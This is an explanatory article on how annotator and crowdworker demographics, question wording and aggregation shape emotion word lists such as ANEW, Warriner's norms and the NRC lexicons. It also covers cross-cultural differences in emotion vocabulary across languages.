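# Whose emotional associations AI models learn from annotators, crowdworkers and web authors

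## How people's feelings about words become data, and then part of a model

An emotional association is the feeling or evaluation that a word, a group of people or a situation calls up. Most English speakers find "kitten" pleasant and "jail" unpleasant. Language software, from simple programs that score the mood of product reviews to large language models, treats the first word as positive and the second as negative. It gets such associations from paid raters, volunteers who write down everyday facts, and web authors, and these people do not all react alike.

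Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected ratings from people living in the United States. Men reported feeling happier, more excited and more in control than women did when they read the names of weapons. The differences were statistically significant for firearms and for "bow". A difference on any single word is weak evidence, because at the 1% level the researchers used, chance alone would flag about 139 of the 13,915 words on each scale, and they counted fewer than 100 that differed between men and women. The pattern across the category is better evidence, since on every scale men gave the higher rating to more of the weapon words than chance would explain. The result for "bow" is also harder to interpret because raters saw the word without context, and some may have pictured a ribbon.

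That project used the three scales researchers most often use for words. Valence is how pleasant something feels, arousal is how exciting it feels, and dominance is how much in control the reader feels. Each rater scored about 350 words from 1 to 9 on one scale, working quickly from first reactions. "Happiness" scored 8.48 for valence and "murder" scored 1.48, while "insanity" scored 7.79 for arousal and "librarian" scored 1.75. The list also includes kinds of people, and their scores start to look like social attitudes. Raters found both "police officer" and "firefighter" highly arousing, but felt negative about police officers and positive about firefighters.

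### From reactions to a word list

An annotator is a person who labels or rates data, and a crowdworker is an annotator who works through an online platform. Several annotators usually rate each word; most words in the list above had between 18 and 30 ratings per scale. Researchers then combine the answers into one label or score by averaging them or taking the most common answer, which is called aggregation. Average ratings of words on scales such as valence are called affective norms. An emotion lexicon is any list of words with emotion labels or scores that people use to measure feeling in text.

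The wording of the question affects what ends up in the list. Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986), in *Words high and low in pleasantness*, told college students to rate words by how the words made them feel, not by how they thought people in general would rate them. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, describes several widely used lexicons whose annotators instead had to judge how speakers of the language perceive a word. Answers to that question vary less, but they record a rater's estimate of other people's feelings. A group with unusual reactions could disappear from such a lexicon without being outvoted, because its members reported the common view.

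Cleaning the data also involves judgement. Warriner and colleagues reversed the ratings of anyone whose answers ran opposite to the average, about 9% of the ratings, reasoning that these people had probably read the scale backwards. Some had marked "jail" as making them very happy. The researchers then dropped any remaining set of ratings that correlated with the average at less than .10, which left 95% of the original valence ratings but only 74% of those for dominance. The threshold is low, and it probably caught mostly careless raters. But because the researchers judged carelessness by agreement with everyone else, a rater who honestly felt differently about control would have looked much like a careless one.

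### The routes into a model

The most direct way for software to use an emotion lexicon is to look up each word of a text and average the scores. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) notes that developers also use lexicons to support neural networks that recognise emotion. Ratings can also be used to estimate scores for words that nobody rated. Warriner and colleagues describe how Bestgen and Vincze did this for more than 17,000 words, starting from about 1,000 rated ones. They scored each new word from the rated words closest to it in meaning, and using 30 of these neighbours worked best. The estimates correlated .71 with human ratings for valence, .60 for dominance and .56 for arousal, which is good enough to be useful. Because the estimates are based on the original ratings, any slant in those ratings can carry over to thousands of other words.

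Feelings about words also become data through labels on whole texts. Annotators read a tweet, a headline or a line of dialogue and choose an emotion from a short list, typically anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise. Developers then train a program to reproduce the choices. In most projects, the label names the emotion the annotator thinks the writer expressed. In others, the data are the annotators' own reactions. For *BU-NEmo*, Reardon, Paik and colleagues gathered about 15,000 emotional responses to headlines and pictures from 840 news articles on gun violence in the United States. With a subject like that, one would want to know who was responding. In *Emotion Analysis in NLP*, Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues (2024) reviewed 154 papers, more than 50 of which introduced a new dataset. Yet only a few mentioned collecting the annotators' age, gender or similar details, and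 most of those made no use of them.

A commonsense knowledge base is a store of everyday statements, such as "a knife is for cutting", that programs can use. Volunteers or paid workers write many of these statements. They aren't asked to rate words, so any feelings enter the data through what they choose to write down. One contributor might connect a knife with cooking and another with stabbing. Both statements are true, but a program that finds only one of them will represent knives one-sidedly.

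Web text is the largest route by volume. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Here too, there are no raters. The model learns associations from which words appear near each other. A model trained on text where "pistol" mostly appears near "robbery" and "victim" will continue a sentence about pistols differently from one trained on text where it mostly appears near "range" and "trophy". Makers of lexicons have long relied on the same pattern. Mohammad explains that some lexicons are built directly from large collections of text, on the assumption that a word shares the emotion of the emotional words it tends to appear near. Some of those pairings are accidental, which introduces errors. Web text also gives more weight to people who post every day than to people who never post, because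 they contribute far more of it.

Later in training, people compare two answers from the model and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Usually a second model learns to predict these choices and scores new answers automatically, so a limited pool of raters can affect everything the finished product writes. A rater who finds an answer cold, or a joke about guns distasteful, can register that reaction just by picking the other answer.

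These routes can overlap. Many lexicons and labelled datasets are public, and copies may well be in the web text that a language model trains on. That makes it hard to tell which people a given association came from.

### Who works on the crowd platforms

Much of the paid rating and labelling goes through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. As Mohammad warns, crowdworkers differ systematically from the general population. How they differ depends on the platform, the year and the settings of the job. The Mechanical Turk workers who rated words for Warriner and colleagues in 2012 all said they lived in the United States, and about 60% were women. More than half were 30 or younger, and only 12% were 50 or older. Most had some college education or a bachelor's degree. These figures are too old to describe the platform's workers today.

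Prolific says on its recruitment page, *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, that it has more than 200,000 active participants and offers over 300 filters for choosing among them, along with quotas and representative samples. Researchers can draw a balanced sample from an unbalanced pool, or the reverse, so the platform's make-up is a poor guide to that of any one dataset. Finding out who annotated a dataset requires its own records, which Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found seldom exist.

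### What an average does with a mixed sample

When researchers average their ratings, the effect of the sample's make-up is simple arithmetic. The published score equals the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the ratings times that group's mean:

score = (share of group 1 × mean of group 1) + (share of group 2 × mean of group 2) + …

In an invented example, women give a weapon word a mean valence of 3.0 and men give it 4.5. If 60% of the sample is female, the published score is 0.60 × 3.0 + 0.40 × 4.5 = 3.6. If 37% is female, it is 0.37 × 3.0 + 0.63 × 4.5, or about 3.9. The score changes even though each group's ratings stay the same, and neither score matches the mean for women or for men.

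The same arithmetic gives a sample's error against a target population. With two groups, the error is the sample's share of women minus the population's, multiplied by the women's mean minus the men's. In the invented example, if half the population is female, the true mean is 3.75. The sample that is 60% female has ten percentage points too many women, so its score is 0.15 too low: 0.10 × (3.0 − 4.5) = −0.15. The error is zero if the sample has the same share of women as the population, or if women and men have the same mean.

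An unbalanced sample of raters can shift the average less than the imbalance suggests. In *Dutch taboo norms*, 32 women and 12 men rated taboo words for arousal, with a mean of 3.69 among the women and 4.48 among the men. The overall average is about 3.91 if each group is weighted by its number of raters, and about 4.09 if the groups are weighted equally. So although almost three-quarters of the raters were women, this moved the average by less than 0.2.

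The shares in the formula are shares of the ratings, which can differ from shares of the people. Men made up about 42% of the valence raters for Warriner and colleagues but supplied 38% of the valence ratings. The formula also holds only for averages, not for majority votes. If 60% of annotators, all from one group, see no anger in a sentence, and the other 40%, all from another group, do see it, an average records 0.4, while a majority vote records "no anger" and omits the smaller group's view. Mohammad adds that users of a lexicon may then mistake the majority's view for the correct one, and has released the individual answers for several lexicons where possible.

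### Skew, difference and inheritance

Showing that a model has inherited one group's feelings about words requires evidence that the sample was skewed toward that group, that its feelings differ from those of other groups, and that the difference reached the model. Discussions of biased data often conflate these three claims, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

A skewed sample does no damage where the groups agree, and they agree on many words. Bellezza and colleagues had 40 men and 36 women rate 399 words for pleasantness. The men's and women's averages correlated at .99, so asking only the men would hardly have changed the order of the words. *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* had a much more lopsided sample of 561 women and 192 men, and the correlations between the sexes were .94 for valence, .84 for dominance and .82 for arousal.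 Warriner and colleagues consider the overall averages perfectly valid for most purposes, but they advise checking for gender differences when the subject is sex, violence or another taboo.

A high correlation can still mislead, because two groups can arrange the words in much the same way while one rates them higher overall or spreads its ratings more widely. In the study by Bellezza and colleagues, men and women rated 19 unpleasant words differently, and in every case the men found the word less unpleasant. Women placed 19% of all the words in the lowest band of the scale, while men placed 7% there. This difference matters little for ranking words, but it affects any count of the very unpleasant words in a text.

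A difference in ratings may not reflect a difference in feeling. Women in that study used both ends of the scale more than men did, which might mean that they reacted more strongly or just that they were more willing to choose extreme ratings. The same researchers had tried to tell the two apart with a surprise memory test. Students remembered extreme words better than mild ones. If women had felt the words more strongly, one would expect this advantage to be larger for them, but it wasn't. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that women's feelings were stronger, but left the question open.

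When groups rate a word differently, that difference carries into a program that looks words up in a lexicon, because the program uses the published score. To find out whether it reached a language model, someone has to ask the model to rate the words and compare its ratings with each group's separately. Even a close match with one group leaves the source uncertain. If a model rates "revolver" the way men do, the cause may be a mostly male panel of raters, or it may just as well be training text that included many posts by gun collectors.

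## Ratings of single English words: how far groups of raters differ

Most research on how people feel about English words relies on a few lists. The oldest still in wide use is the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999. Psychology students scored its 1,034 words from 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and dominance. *Characterization of the Affective Norms for English Words by discrete emotional categories*, by Stevenson, Mikels and James, later described the same words in terms of separate emotions.

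Crowd platforms made much longer lists affordable. Warriner and colleagues paid workers 75 cents for a batch of words that took around 14 minutes to rate, and covered 13,915 words in eleven weeks. For the NRC Emotion Lexicon, built at the National Research Council Canada (NRC), Mohammad and Turney asked workers how strongly each word was associated with eight emotions, including anger, joy and trust (*Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, 2013). *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) introduced the NRC VAD Lexicon, named after those three scales, and *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extended it.

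| Word list | Entries | Raters' task | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEW (1999) | 1,034 | Score each word from 1 to 9 on all three scales | Psychology students |
| Warriner and colleagues (2013) | 13,915 | Score each word from 1 to 9 on one scale | 1,827 US residents; about 60% women; 45% aged 21 to 30 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon (2011) | About 14,000 | Judge the strength of a word's link with eight emotions | About 2,200 workers for the first 8,883 terms; native or fluent English speakers |
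| NRC VAD Lexicon (2018) | 20,007 | Pick the highest and lowest of four words | About 1,000 per scale, worldwide; 63% men and 70% aged 35 or under among 991 who answered a survey |
| NRC VAD Lexicon v2 (2025) | 55,001 | Score each new term from −3 to 3 | About 95% in the US; average age 34; 53% women among those who gave a gender |

Most raters were women in the 2013 sample and men in the 2018 sample, though the 2018 figures cover only the 55% of raters who chose to answer the survey. As far as the records show, none of the crowd samples had many older people.

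### Rating scales and best-worst choices

On a rating scale, two people with the same feeling can give different numbers, because one saves 1 and 9 for extremes and the other uses them freely. Best-worst scaling avoids this by asking for comparisons. For the 2018 list, workers saw four words at a time and picked the one most associated with happiness or pleasure and the one least associated with it. If someone picks A as the highest and D as the lowest, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons and leave only B against C open. Each word appeared in eight different sets, and at least six people answered each set, so a score rests on about 48 judgments:

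score = (times picked as highest − times picked as lowest) ÷ times shown

If people picked a word as highest 30 times and as lowest 6 times out of 48, it scores 0.5. Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The method can hide differences between groups. If men found every word slightly more pleasant than women did, both groups would still rank the words in the same order, so their scores would not show the difference. A rating scale would show it, but mixed in with any difference in how the groups use numbers.

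Screening can also hide differences. Mohammad answered about 2% of the questions in advance and discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 80% of those answers, so the remaining raters had all broadly agreed with the researcher on those questions.

### Swear words, sex and weapons

Warriner and colleagues compared men with women, raters under 30 with older ones, and raters who had at least an associate's degree with those who had less education. Over the whole list, the gaps were small. Men's ratings averaged 5.13 for valence and 4.38 for arousal, while women's averaged 5.00 and 4.10. These gaps are statistically significant, but with nearly 14,000 words in each average, almost any gap would be. They are about a tenth of the typical spread among people rating the same word.

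The larger differences were in particular subjects, such as taboo words, sexual terms and weapons, which men tended to rate higher than women did on all three scales. Women gave clearly higher ratings to only a few words in these groups. Raters also disagreed more about taboo and sexual words than about other words with similar average ratings, which the researchers attribute partly to gender.

Some of the pattern may arise because men rated words in general as slightly more pleasant and more exciting than women did, so they would be expected to give higher scores to more than half the words in any category. That can't explain the result for dominance, where the overall averages for men and women were almost identical (4.83 and 4.81). Men seem to have felt more in control than women when they read these words.

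The effect of a word's frequency on its ratings also differed between men and women. Women rated rare words more negatively than men did and common words more positively, so their valence ratings covered a wider range. Men rated common words as clearly less exciting than rare ones, while women's arousal ratings hardly changed with frequency. Common words make up most of any ordinary text, so the raters' gender could affect a program's average arousal score for a text more than one would expect from the number of disputed words.

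Among raters with less education, younger people gave higher valence and arousal ratings than older people, but age made little difference to either rating among the more educated. A finding about young raters therefore depends on how many of them had degrees.

### How much of the difference is noise

Warriner and colleagues' figures seem to conflict. Fewer than 100 words per scale differed significantly between groups at the 1% level, except for education and arousal, where nearly 200 did. Yet the groups' arousal ratings correlated at only .467 to .516, which looks like serious disagreement.

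The low count is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Each word had only about 8 valence ratings from men and 13 from women. With 10 in each group and the average standard deviation of 1.68, the smallest gap that reaches the 1% level is:

2.88 × 1.68 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.2 points

The threshold for a two-sided test with groups of this size is 2.88. In ANEW, 2.2 points is the distance between "hat" (5.69) and "joke" (7.88). Arousal ratings vary more from person to person, so the gap must be about 3 points to pass the test. If men and women truly differed by a full point in how pleasant they found a word, the test would detect it only about 9% of the time. The count therefore rules out many very large differences, but there could still be many moderate ones. In most comparisons, fewer words passed than chance alone would produce, so the words that did pass are an unreliable guide to which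 ones people really disagree about.

Small samples also lower the correlations between groups, because an average of 10 people's ratings is noisy, and two noisy averages correlate poorly even if the groups feel exactly the same. These correlations should therefore be compared with the correlation between randomly formed groups, known as split-half reliability. To calculate it, researchers randomly divide the raters into two halves, compute each word's score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Warriner and colleagues report split-half reliabilities of .914 for valence, .689 for arousal and .770 for dominance.

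What these figures mean depends on a detail that the researchers do not state. Two halves are each smaller than the full sample, so their correlation understates how reliable the full average is. Many researchers therefore adjust it upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula:

full reliability = 2 × correlation of halves ÷ (1 + correlation of halves)

If .689 is an adjusted figure, the random halves correlated at only about .53 (.689 ÷ (2 − .689)), barely higher than the correlation between men and women. If .689 is unadjusted, dividing raters by gender, age or education rather than at random lowers agreement a great deal.

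| Groups compared | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | .789 | .516 | .593 |
| Older and younger | .818 | .500 | .591 |
| More and less education | .831 | .467 | .608 |
| Random halves, if the published figures are adjusted | .84 | .53 | .63 |
| Random halves, if they are unadjusted | .914 | .689 | .770 |

The number of significant words suggests which reading is right. The lower the correlation between two groups, the larger the typical gap between their averages, and the more words should pass the test. For education and arousal, if the published figure is adjusted, the variance of the gaps is (1 − .467) ÷ (1 − .53), or about 1.1 times what random halves would produce. If it is unadjusted, the ratio is (1 − .467) ÷ (1 − .689), or about 1.7. Assuming groups of equal size and roughly normal ratings, about 200 words should pass if the figure is adjusted and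 nearly 600 if it is not. The researchers found nearly 200, which suggests that the figure is adjusted.

For gender and valence, the same calculation predicts roughly 300 words if the figure is adjusted and more than 1,100 if it isn't. They found fewer than 100. Neither prediction is close, but the second is much further off. The published reliabilities are probably adjusted, and most of the apparent disagreement about arousal is probably noise.

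Dividing each group correlation by the one for random halves gives a rough estimate of how closely the groups would agree if each had unlimited raters. By this estimate, men's and women's ratings would correlate at about .94 for valence, .98 for arousal and .95 for dominance. The lowest figure is .89, for arousal ratings by groups with different levels of education. On this evidence, the groups would rank the whole list in nearly the same order, which supports the researchers' view that the overall averages are valid for general use. But a correlation over 13,915 words depends mostly on words such as "grain" and "statue", so men and women could disagree sharply about a few dozen sexual terms without changing it much.

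The age comparison is also limited because "older" meant 30 or over, and only 12% of the raters were 50 or over. A comparison with elderly people might give different results. In *Affective Norms for Italian Words in Older Adults*, younger and older Italians' ratings correlated at .93 for valence but only .58 for arousal, and the older group's average arousal rating was half a point lower.

### Women and men choosing between the same words

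Mohammad also tested group differences for the 2018 list by measuring how often two people made the same choice on each set of four words that at least two women and two men had answered. On valence, two women agreed 56.55% of the time, two men 56.88%, and a woman and a man 56.41%. Even people who feel alike will often disagree on this task, because a set may contain two words that are almost equally pleasant.

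Mohammad concludes that men share a common understanding of valence and dominance more than women do, and that the reverse is true for arousal. The differences in agreement are tiny, at most one percentage point. On arousal, two women agreed 44.15% of the time and two men 43.80%. The widest gap was on dominance, where two women agreed 42.55% of the time and two men 43.55%.

These comparisons mix up two questions: whether one group is more consistent than the other, and whether the groups prefer different words. The mixed pairs help to separate them. If women and men choose each word equally often, all three agreement rates will be the same, apart from noise. If their preferences differ, the mixed rate will fall below the average of the other two by a predictable amount:

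shortfall = ½ × sum of (women's share − men's share)², over the words they could choose

On valence, the shortfall in agreement is about 0.3 percentage points, but even a drop this small can accompany a modest difference in preferences. If the disagreement in each set concerned two of the four words, the shares of women and men choosing a word would typically differ by about 5.5 points, such as 60% of women and 54.5% of men. On dominance, the shortfall is only 0.02 points, which implies that women and men made almost the same choices, although men were more consistent.

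Even the valence result may be due to chance. Mohammad found many of the gaps statistically significant, with each agreement rate based on 1 to 1.5 million pairs of judgments. But these pairs aren't independent. If three women and three men answer a question, their six answers make 15 pairs, and each person's answer appears in five of them. The same person also answers many questions. If each rate were based on a million independent pairs, the gap of 0.33 percentage points between women and men on valence would be nearly five standard errors. If the overlap made those pairs only as informative as 100,000 independent ones, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance.

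As a check, Mohammad divided workers by whether their ID numbers were odd or even and found no significant differences between the two groups. This is reassuring, but it is only one arbitrary division. Repeating the check with hundreds of random divisions would show how often chance produces gaps as large as those for gender.

Some personality differences were bigger. When rating dominance, people who described themselves as conscientious agreed with one another 44.38% of the time, compared with 41.36% for those who described themselves as easygoing. The conscientious raters may have agreed more because they answered more carefully, rather than because they share a particular view of power.

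### The question can matter more than the raters

The two large lists of valence, arousal and dominance ratings differ more than men's and women's ratings do within either list. Over the 13,915 words they share, their scores correlate at .814 for valence, .615 for arousal and only .326 for dominance. Noise can't account for the low dominance correlation, because given the published reliabilities, two lists that measured the same thing should correlate at more than .8.

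One sample of raters was mostly female and American, while the other came from around the world and was mostly male, at least among those who answered the survey. But within Warriner and colleagues' sample, men's and women's dominance ratings correlated at .593, even though the small groups made the ratings noisy, so a different gender mix is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

The wording of the questions is a better explanation. Warriner and colleagues asked raters how in control they felt when reading a word, while Mohammad asked which word was most associated with being powerful, influential or in control. An earthquake is powerful, but reading about one doesn't make people feel in control, and "earthquake" has one of the lowest dominance scores in the 2013 list, at 2.14. A developer who swaps one list for the other would change both what "dominance" means and whose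 ratings are used.

Mohammad also points to the greater reliability of the 2018 list. On the shared words, its split-half correlation for arousal is .905, compared with the .689 that Warriner and colleagues report. The first figure is an unadjusted correlation between halves. If the second is adjusted, its unadjusted equivalent is about .53, and the newer list's advantage is larger than the gap between the reported figures. Part of the advantage comes from having 48 judgments per word, compared with about 20 ratings in the older list.

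The 2025 version returned to a rating scale for its new terms and reached split-half correlations of .99 for valence, .98 for arousal and .96 for dominance, with only about eight answers per term. The wording probably helped raise these correlations here too, because Mohammad told raters to choose the answers that most English speakers would agree with, and such answers vary less than personal reactions do.

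A high split-half correlation means that another set of raters from the same pool, answering the same question, would give nearly the same scores. It doesn't show how people outside the pool would answer, because neither half includes them. Mohammad describes the 2025 scores as the judgments of American native speakers.

### Five answers per word in the NRC Emotion Lexicon

The NRC Emotion Lexicon used much smaller panels. Mohammad and Turney paid four cents per term and asked five workers about each one. On average, about 4.4 answers per term passed their checks. Workers chose among four strengths of association. The researchers then combined "none" with "weak" and "moderate" with "strong" and kept the majority answer, so three people were usually enough to attach an emotion to a word.

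About 2,216 workers contributed, but some 300 of them supplied more than 33,000 of the 38,726 sets of answers. The researchers had already discarded the work of 111 people whose rate of agreement with the majority was unusually far from the average.

Small panels can turn a minority's reaction into the recorded label. If 30% of workers associate a word with anger, a random panel of five will have a majority who do so about 16% of the time. Across thousands of words and eight emotions, this could produce many labels most workers would reject. All five workers agreed in about 61% of cases, but most words have no link to most emotions, which makes agreement easy. Fleiss's kappa, which allows for this, averaged .29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from .39 for anger and sadness to .14 for anticipation.

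The researchers worded their question partly to raise agreement. In a pilot with about 2,100 terms, they asked one set of workers which emotions a word evokes and another set which emotions it is associated with. All five workers agreed 55.8% of the time on the first question and 61.0% on the second, so the researchers used the second. They suspect that people asked what a word evokes draw on their own experiences, which vary from person to person.

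Some entries in the finished lexicon are disturbing. In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) point out that it links "lesbian" and "fat" with disgust and sadness, and "mosque" with anger. Many other entries are merely strange, such as "tree", which has six emotions, including anger and disgust. Zad and colleagues estimate that simple errors and biases affect a few hundred entries, and that at least 600 more have labels that fit only in particular contexts.

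Some odd labels arise because the lexicon doesn't separate nouns from verbs, so "console" is labelled with sadness even when it means a small table. Workers judged each sense of a word separately, but Mohammad explains that the word-level version keeps every emotion that won a majority for any sense. Zad and colleagues also blame the form of the question, arguing that asking how much a word is associated with anger encourages people to search for a connection. That may have had some effect, but "not associated" was always an option, and it was the most common answer for about 83% of word-emotion pairs.

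None of this explains "mosque" very well. Three workers may have felt hostile to mosques, or they may have been reporting hostility they knew other people felt, and the label is the same in both cases. Mohammad accepts that such biases have entered emotion lexicons and advises users to remove entries where necessary, but notes that these entries can also serve as evidence of historical prejudice.

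Zad and colleagues produced a corrected version of the lexicon by separating the parts of speech, comparing the entries with other dictionaries, and checking all 6,166 combinations of word and part of speech. Two of the paper's three authors did the checking. They agreed closely and marked 2,480 combinations as neutral. ELRA, a catalogue of language data, lists a revised lexicon from this work with 5,916 entries. The correction replaces the judgments of a large but skewed crowd with those of two people, who also had to decide which words ought to be neutral.

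To test it, they ran a program that labels emotions in fairy tales, using only sentences on which the original annotators had fully agreed. The program's score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of correct labels it found, rose from .435 to .484 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing labels from "tree" and "stone" may well help with fairy tales, but the test provides little evidence about "lesbian" or "mosque", which matter more in other uses. *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011), the list's home page, mentions research on detecting hate speech and abusive language, where a program that counts "lesbian" as a word of disgust could treat an ordinary mention of lesbians as hostile.

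## Emotion words across languages and cultures

The word lists described so far record English speakers' reactions to English words. Developers also use these lists for other languages, usually by translating the words and keeping the scores. That works only if a word and its translation evoke much the same feeling.

Persian speakers use one word, *ænduh*, for both grief and regret. Speakers of the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. A dictionary might translate both words as "grief" and miss this difference. Linguists use the term colexification for cases where a language has one word for two concepts that other languages name separately. Languages often colexify concepts that their speakers see as similar, so colexification is useful evidence of how speakers relate emotions to each other.

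### Emotion networks in 2,474 languages

Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 spoken languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). They drew a network for each of 20 language families, with a line joining two concepts if languages in the family use one word for both. The more languages do so, the heavier the line. A program then divided each network into communities, clusters of concepts with more links to one another than to the rest.

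The clusters differed a good deal across language families. "Anxiety" was close to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. "Anger" clustered with "envy" in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and with "hate", "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian languages.

To measure how far two families agreed, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of concepts that both families put in the same cluster and corrects for chance:

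index = (shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance) ÷ (average number of pairs per family − shared pairs expected by chance)

Suppose one language family groups fear with anxiety and grief with regret, while another leaves fear alone and groups the other three. Four concepts make six pairs. The first family joins two of them and the second joins three, so the expected number of shared pairs by chance is 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. They share one, grief and regret, so the index is (1 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1) = 0. Identical groupings would score 1.

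The average similarity across all 190 pairs of language families was .09. Among the 57 pairs that were more similar than chance would explain, it was .22. Gaps in dictionaries could also produce low scores, so Jackson and colleagues ran the same analysis on colour words from the same database. Colours averaged .35 across all pairs and .41 across the pairs that were more similar than chance would explain. Emotion vocabulary therefore seems to vary more than colour vocabulary, and not just because the data are incomplete.

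Language families that lie closer together had more similar networks. One would expect some link, because neighbouring peoples trade with, conquer and marry one another and are more likely to share ancestors. The correlation between distance and similarity was −.26, so distance accounts for about 7% of the variation, and the rest has other causes, including noise.

The researchers also looked for something common to all the families. They had 200 online participants rate the concepts on six dimensions, including valence, dominance and activation (also called arousal). They tested how well each dimension predicted the clusters by removing it from a statistical model and measuring how much worse the model fitted. Removing valence worsened the fit by 323.5 points on average and removing activation worsened it by 208.8, while removing any of the other four worsened it by no more than 36. Valence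 was the strongest predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could test, and activation was the strongest in the other six.

This result has two weak points. The model had to distinguish the emotion clusters from five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "nondescript". Neutral words are by definition neither pleasant nor exciting, which may have favoured the two winning dimensions. The 200 online participants also can't have represented the speakers of 2,474 languages, so the analysis relies on each concept being about equally pleasant everywhere. Some Austronesian languages use one word for "pity" and "love". Jackson and colleagues point out that their speakers may see pity as more positive than other people do, or love as more negative, but the shared word doesn't show which.

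### Two readings of the same networks

Universalists about emotion hold that people everywhere are born with a small set of emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, and that languages merely name them. They can point to valence and activation, which organise emotion words in unrelated language families, as signs of a common biology. They can also object that people can distinguish two feelings even if their language has one word for both. English speakers call both a mother's brother and a father's brother "uncle" but know the difference between them, and a Persian speaker may likewise distinguish grief from regret even though one word can mean either.

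Constructionists hold that the body supplies only raw signals, chiefly how good or bad a person feels (valence) and how worked up (activation), and that people learn from those around them to interpret these signals as anger or grief. On this view, valence and activation should be common to all languages, while the finer categories should vary and spread between neighbours. Jackson and colleagues set out these predictions and found both patterns. They count the link with geography as evidence for constructionism, but the support is modest, because neighbours also borrow words from each other, and a borrowed word can bring its double meaning along without changing how anyone feels.

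The weak agreement between language families is stronger evidence against one universalist idea, that basic emotions resemble primary colours. If languages labelled a fixed set of emotions, one would expect the labels to match about as well as colour words do.

In contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that English and Japanese speakers' reports of what they felt matched more closely on specific emotions, which are supposedly learned, than on valence and arousal, which are supposedly universal. The correlations for fear, sadness, amusement and several other emotions exceeded .9, while valence correlated at .74 and arousal at −.065, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two studies measured different things, since languages may group their emotion words by how exciting the emotions are even if their speakers use an excitement scale differently.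 Translating arousal scores requires speakers of both languages to use the scale in the same way.

Mismatched emotion categories matter more to dataset builders than the theoretical dispute does. An English-speaking annotator choosing from the usual short list of emotions would probably label an anxious message as fear. An annotator whose language links anxiety with grief and regret might label it as sadness, and neither choice would be careless.

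### What speakers infer from an emotion word

Dictionaries record which meanings share a word, but the GRID project asked speakers what they take emotion words to imply. Participants rated 24 emotion terms on 142 features, and the data cover 23 languages in 27 countries, according to Soriano Salinas, Fontaine and Scherer's *Surprise in the GRID*. The features include how a person judges the situation, what happens in the body, how the face and voice change, and what the person feels like doing. According to the University of Geneva's *The Grid Project*, participants judged what one can infer when someone in their own cultural group uses the term. Like the makers of some English lexicons, the project therefore collected people's knowledge of a shared convention rather than their private reactions.

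The researchers needed four dimensions to summarise the answers: valence, power, arousal and novelty. *Affective Robotics* gives the proportions for 201 British and 124 Polish participants, most of them women in their early twenties. Valence accounted for 52.9% of the variation, power for 15.5%, arousal for 8.3% and novelty for 5.1%. Power, which resembles dominance, explained more of the variation than arousal, whereas Jackson and colleagues found that dominance predicted almost nothing. The order in GRID depends partly on the questions, because a dimension explains more variation if more of the 142 features relate to it.

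Testa, Triantafyllopoulou and Galati (2016), in *The dimensions of emotional meaning in modern Greek*, raise a more basic objection. GRID's researchers chose the 24 terms and translated them from English, so the study could not include emotions without a common English name. Testa and colleagues started from a Greek dictionary instead. Three native speakers picked out 367 emotion terms, twelve more helped cut these to 33, and 30 people rated how similar each pair was. Valence again came first, and power mattered at least as much as arousal. In earlier work with the same method, Galati found that power also came second in Italian, French, Catalan and Castilian Spanish, but that arousal came second in Portuguese and Romanian.

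Thirty people is a small sample for a language, but the Greek result doesn't depend on a list of features, and it matches GRID's finding that power is a large part of what emotion words mean. Valence is the first dimension in all these designs, but the second dimension differs among them.

### Which feelings people want to have

Two people can agree that excitement is pleasant and still differ over how much of it they want. Psychologists distinguish ideal affect, the feelings a person would like to have, from actual affect, the feelings the person does have.

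Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese in two studies, controlling for how participants actually felt. Both American groups valued excitement and similar states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did, and the Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more than European Americans did. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) describe Chinese Americans as valuing excitement more than people in Hong Kong do and calm more than European Americans do.

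The difference has held up fairly well. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) report that it appeared in behaviour as well as in questionnaires, and that people's goals helped explain it, because those who want to influence others tend to value excitement and those who want to adjust to others tend to value calm. *Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) reports that other research groups had replicated the pattern and that studies had found similar differences with Koreans and Japanese. Each group's average levels varied between studies, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Much of this work also used college students.

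These differences go beyond a contrast between America and East Asia. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* describes Latin American cultures as valuing excitement over calm because lively positive emotion helps people build relationships there. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports large differences in how happy people in different societies would ideally like to be, and finds that many don't want as much happiness as possible. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands differed on all six measures, including how arousing they found the emotions, where the researchers had expected them to agree.

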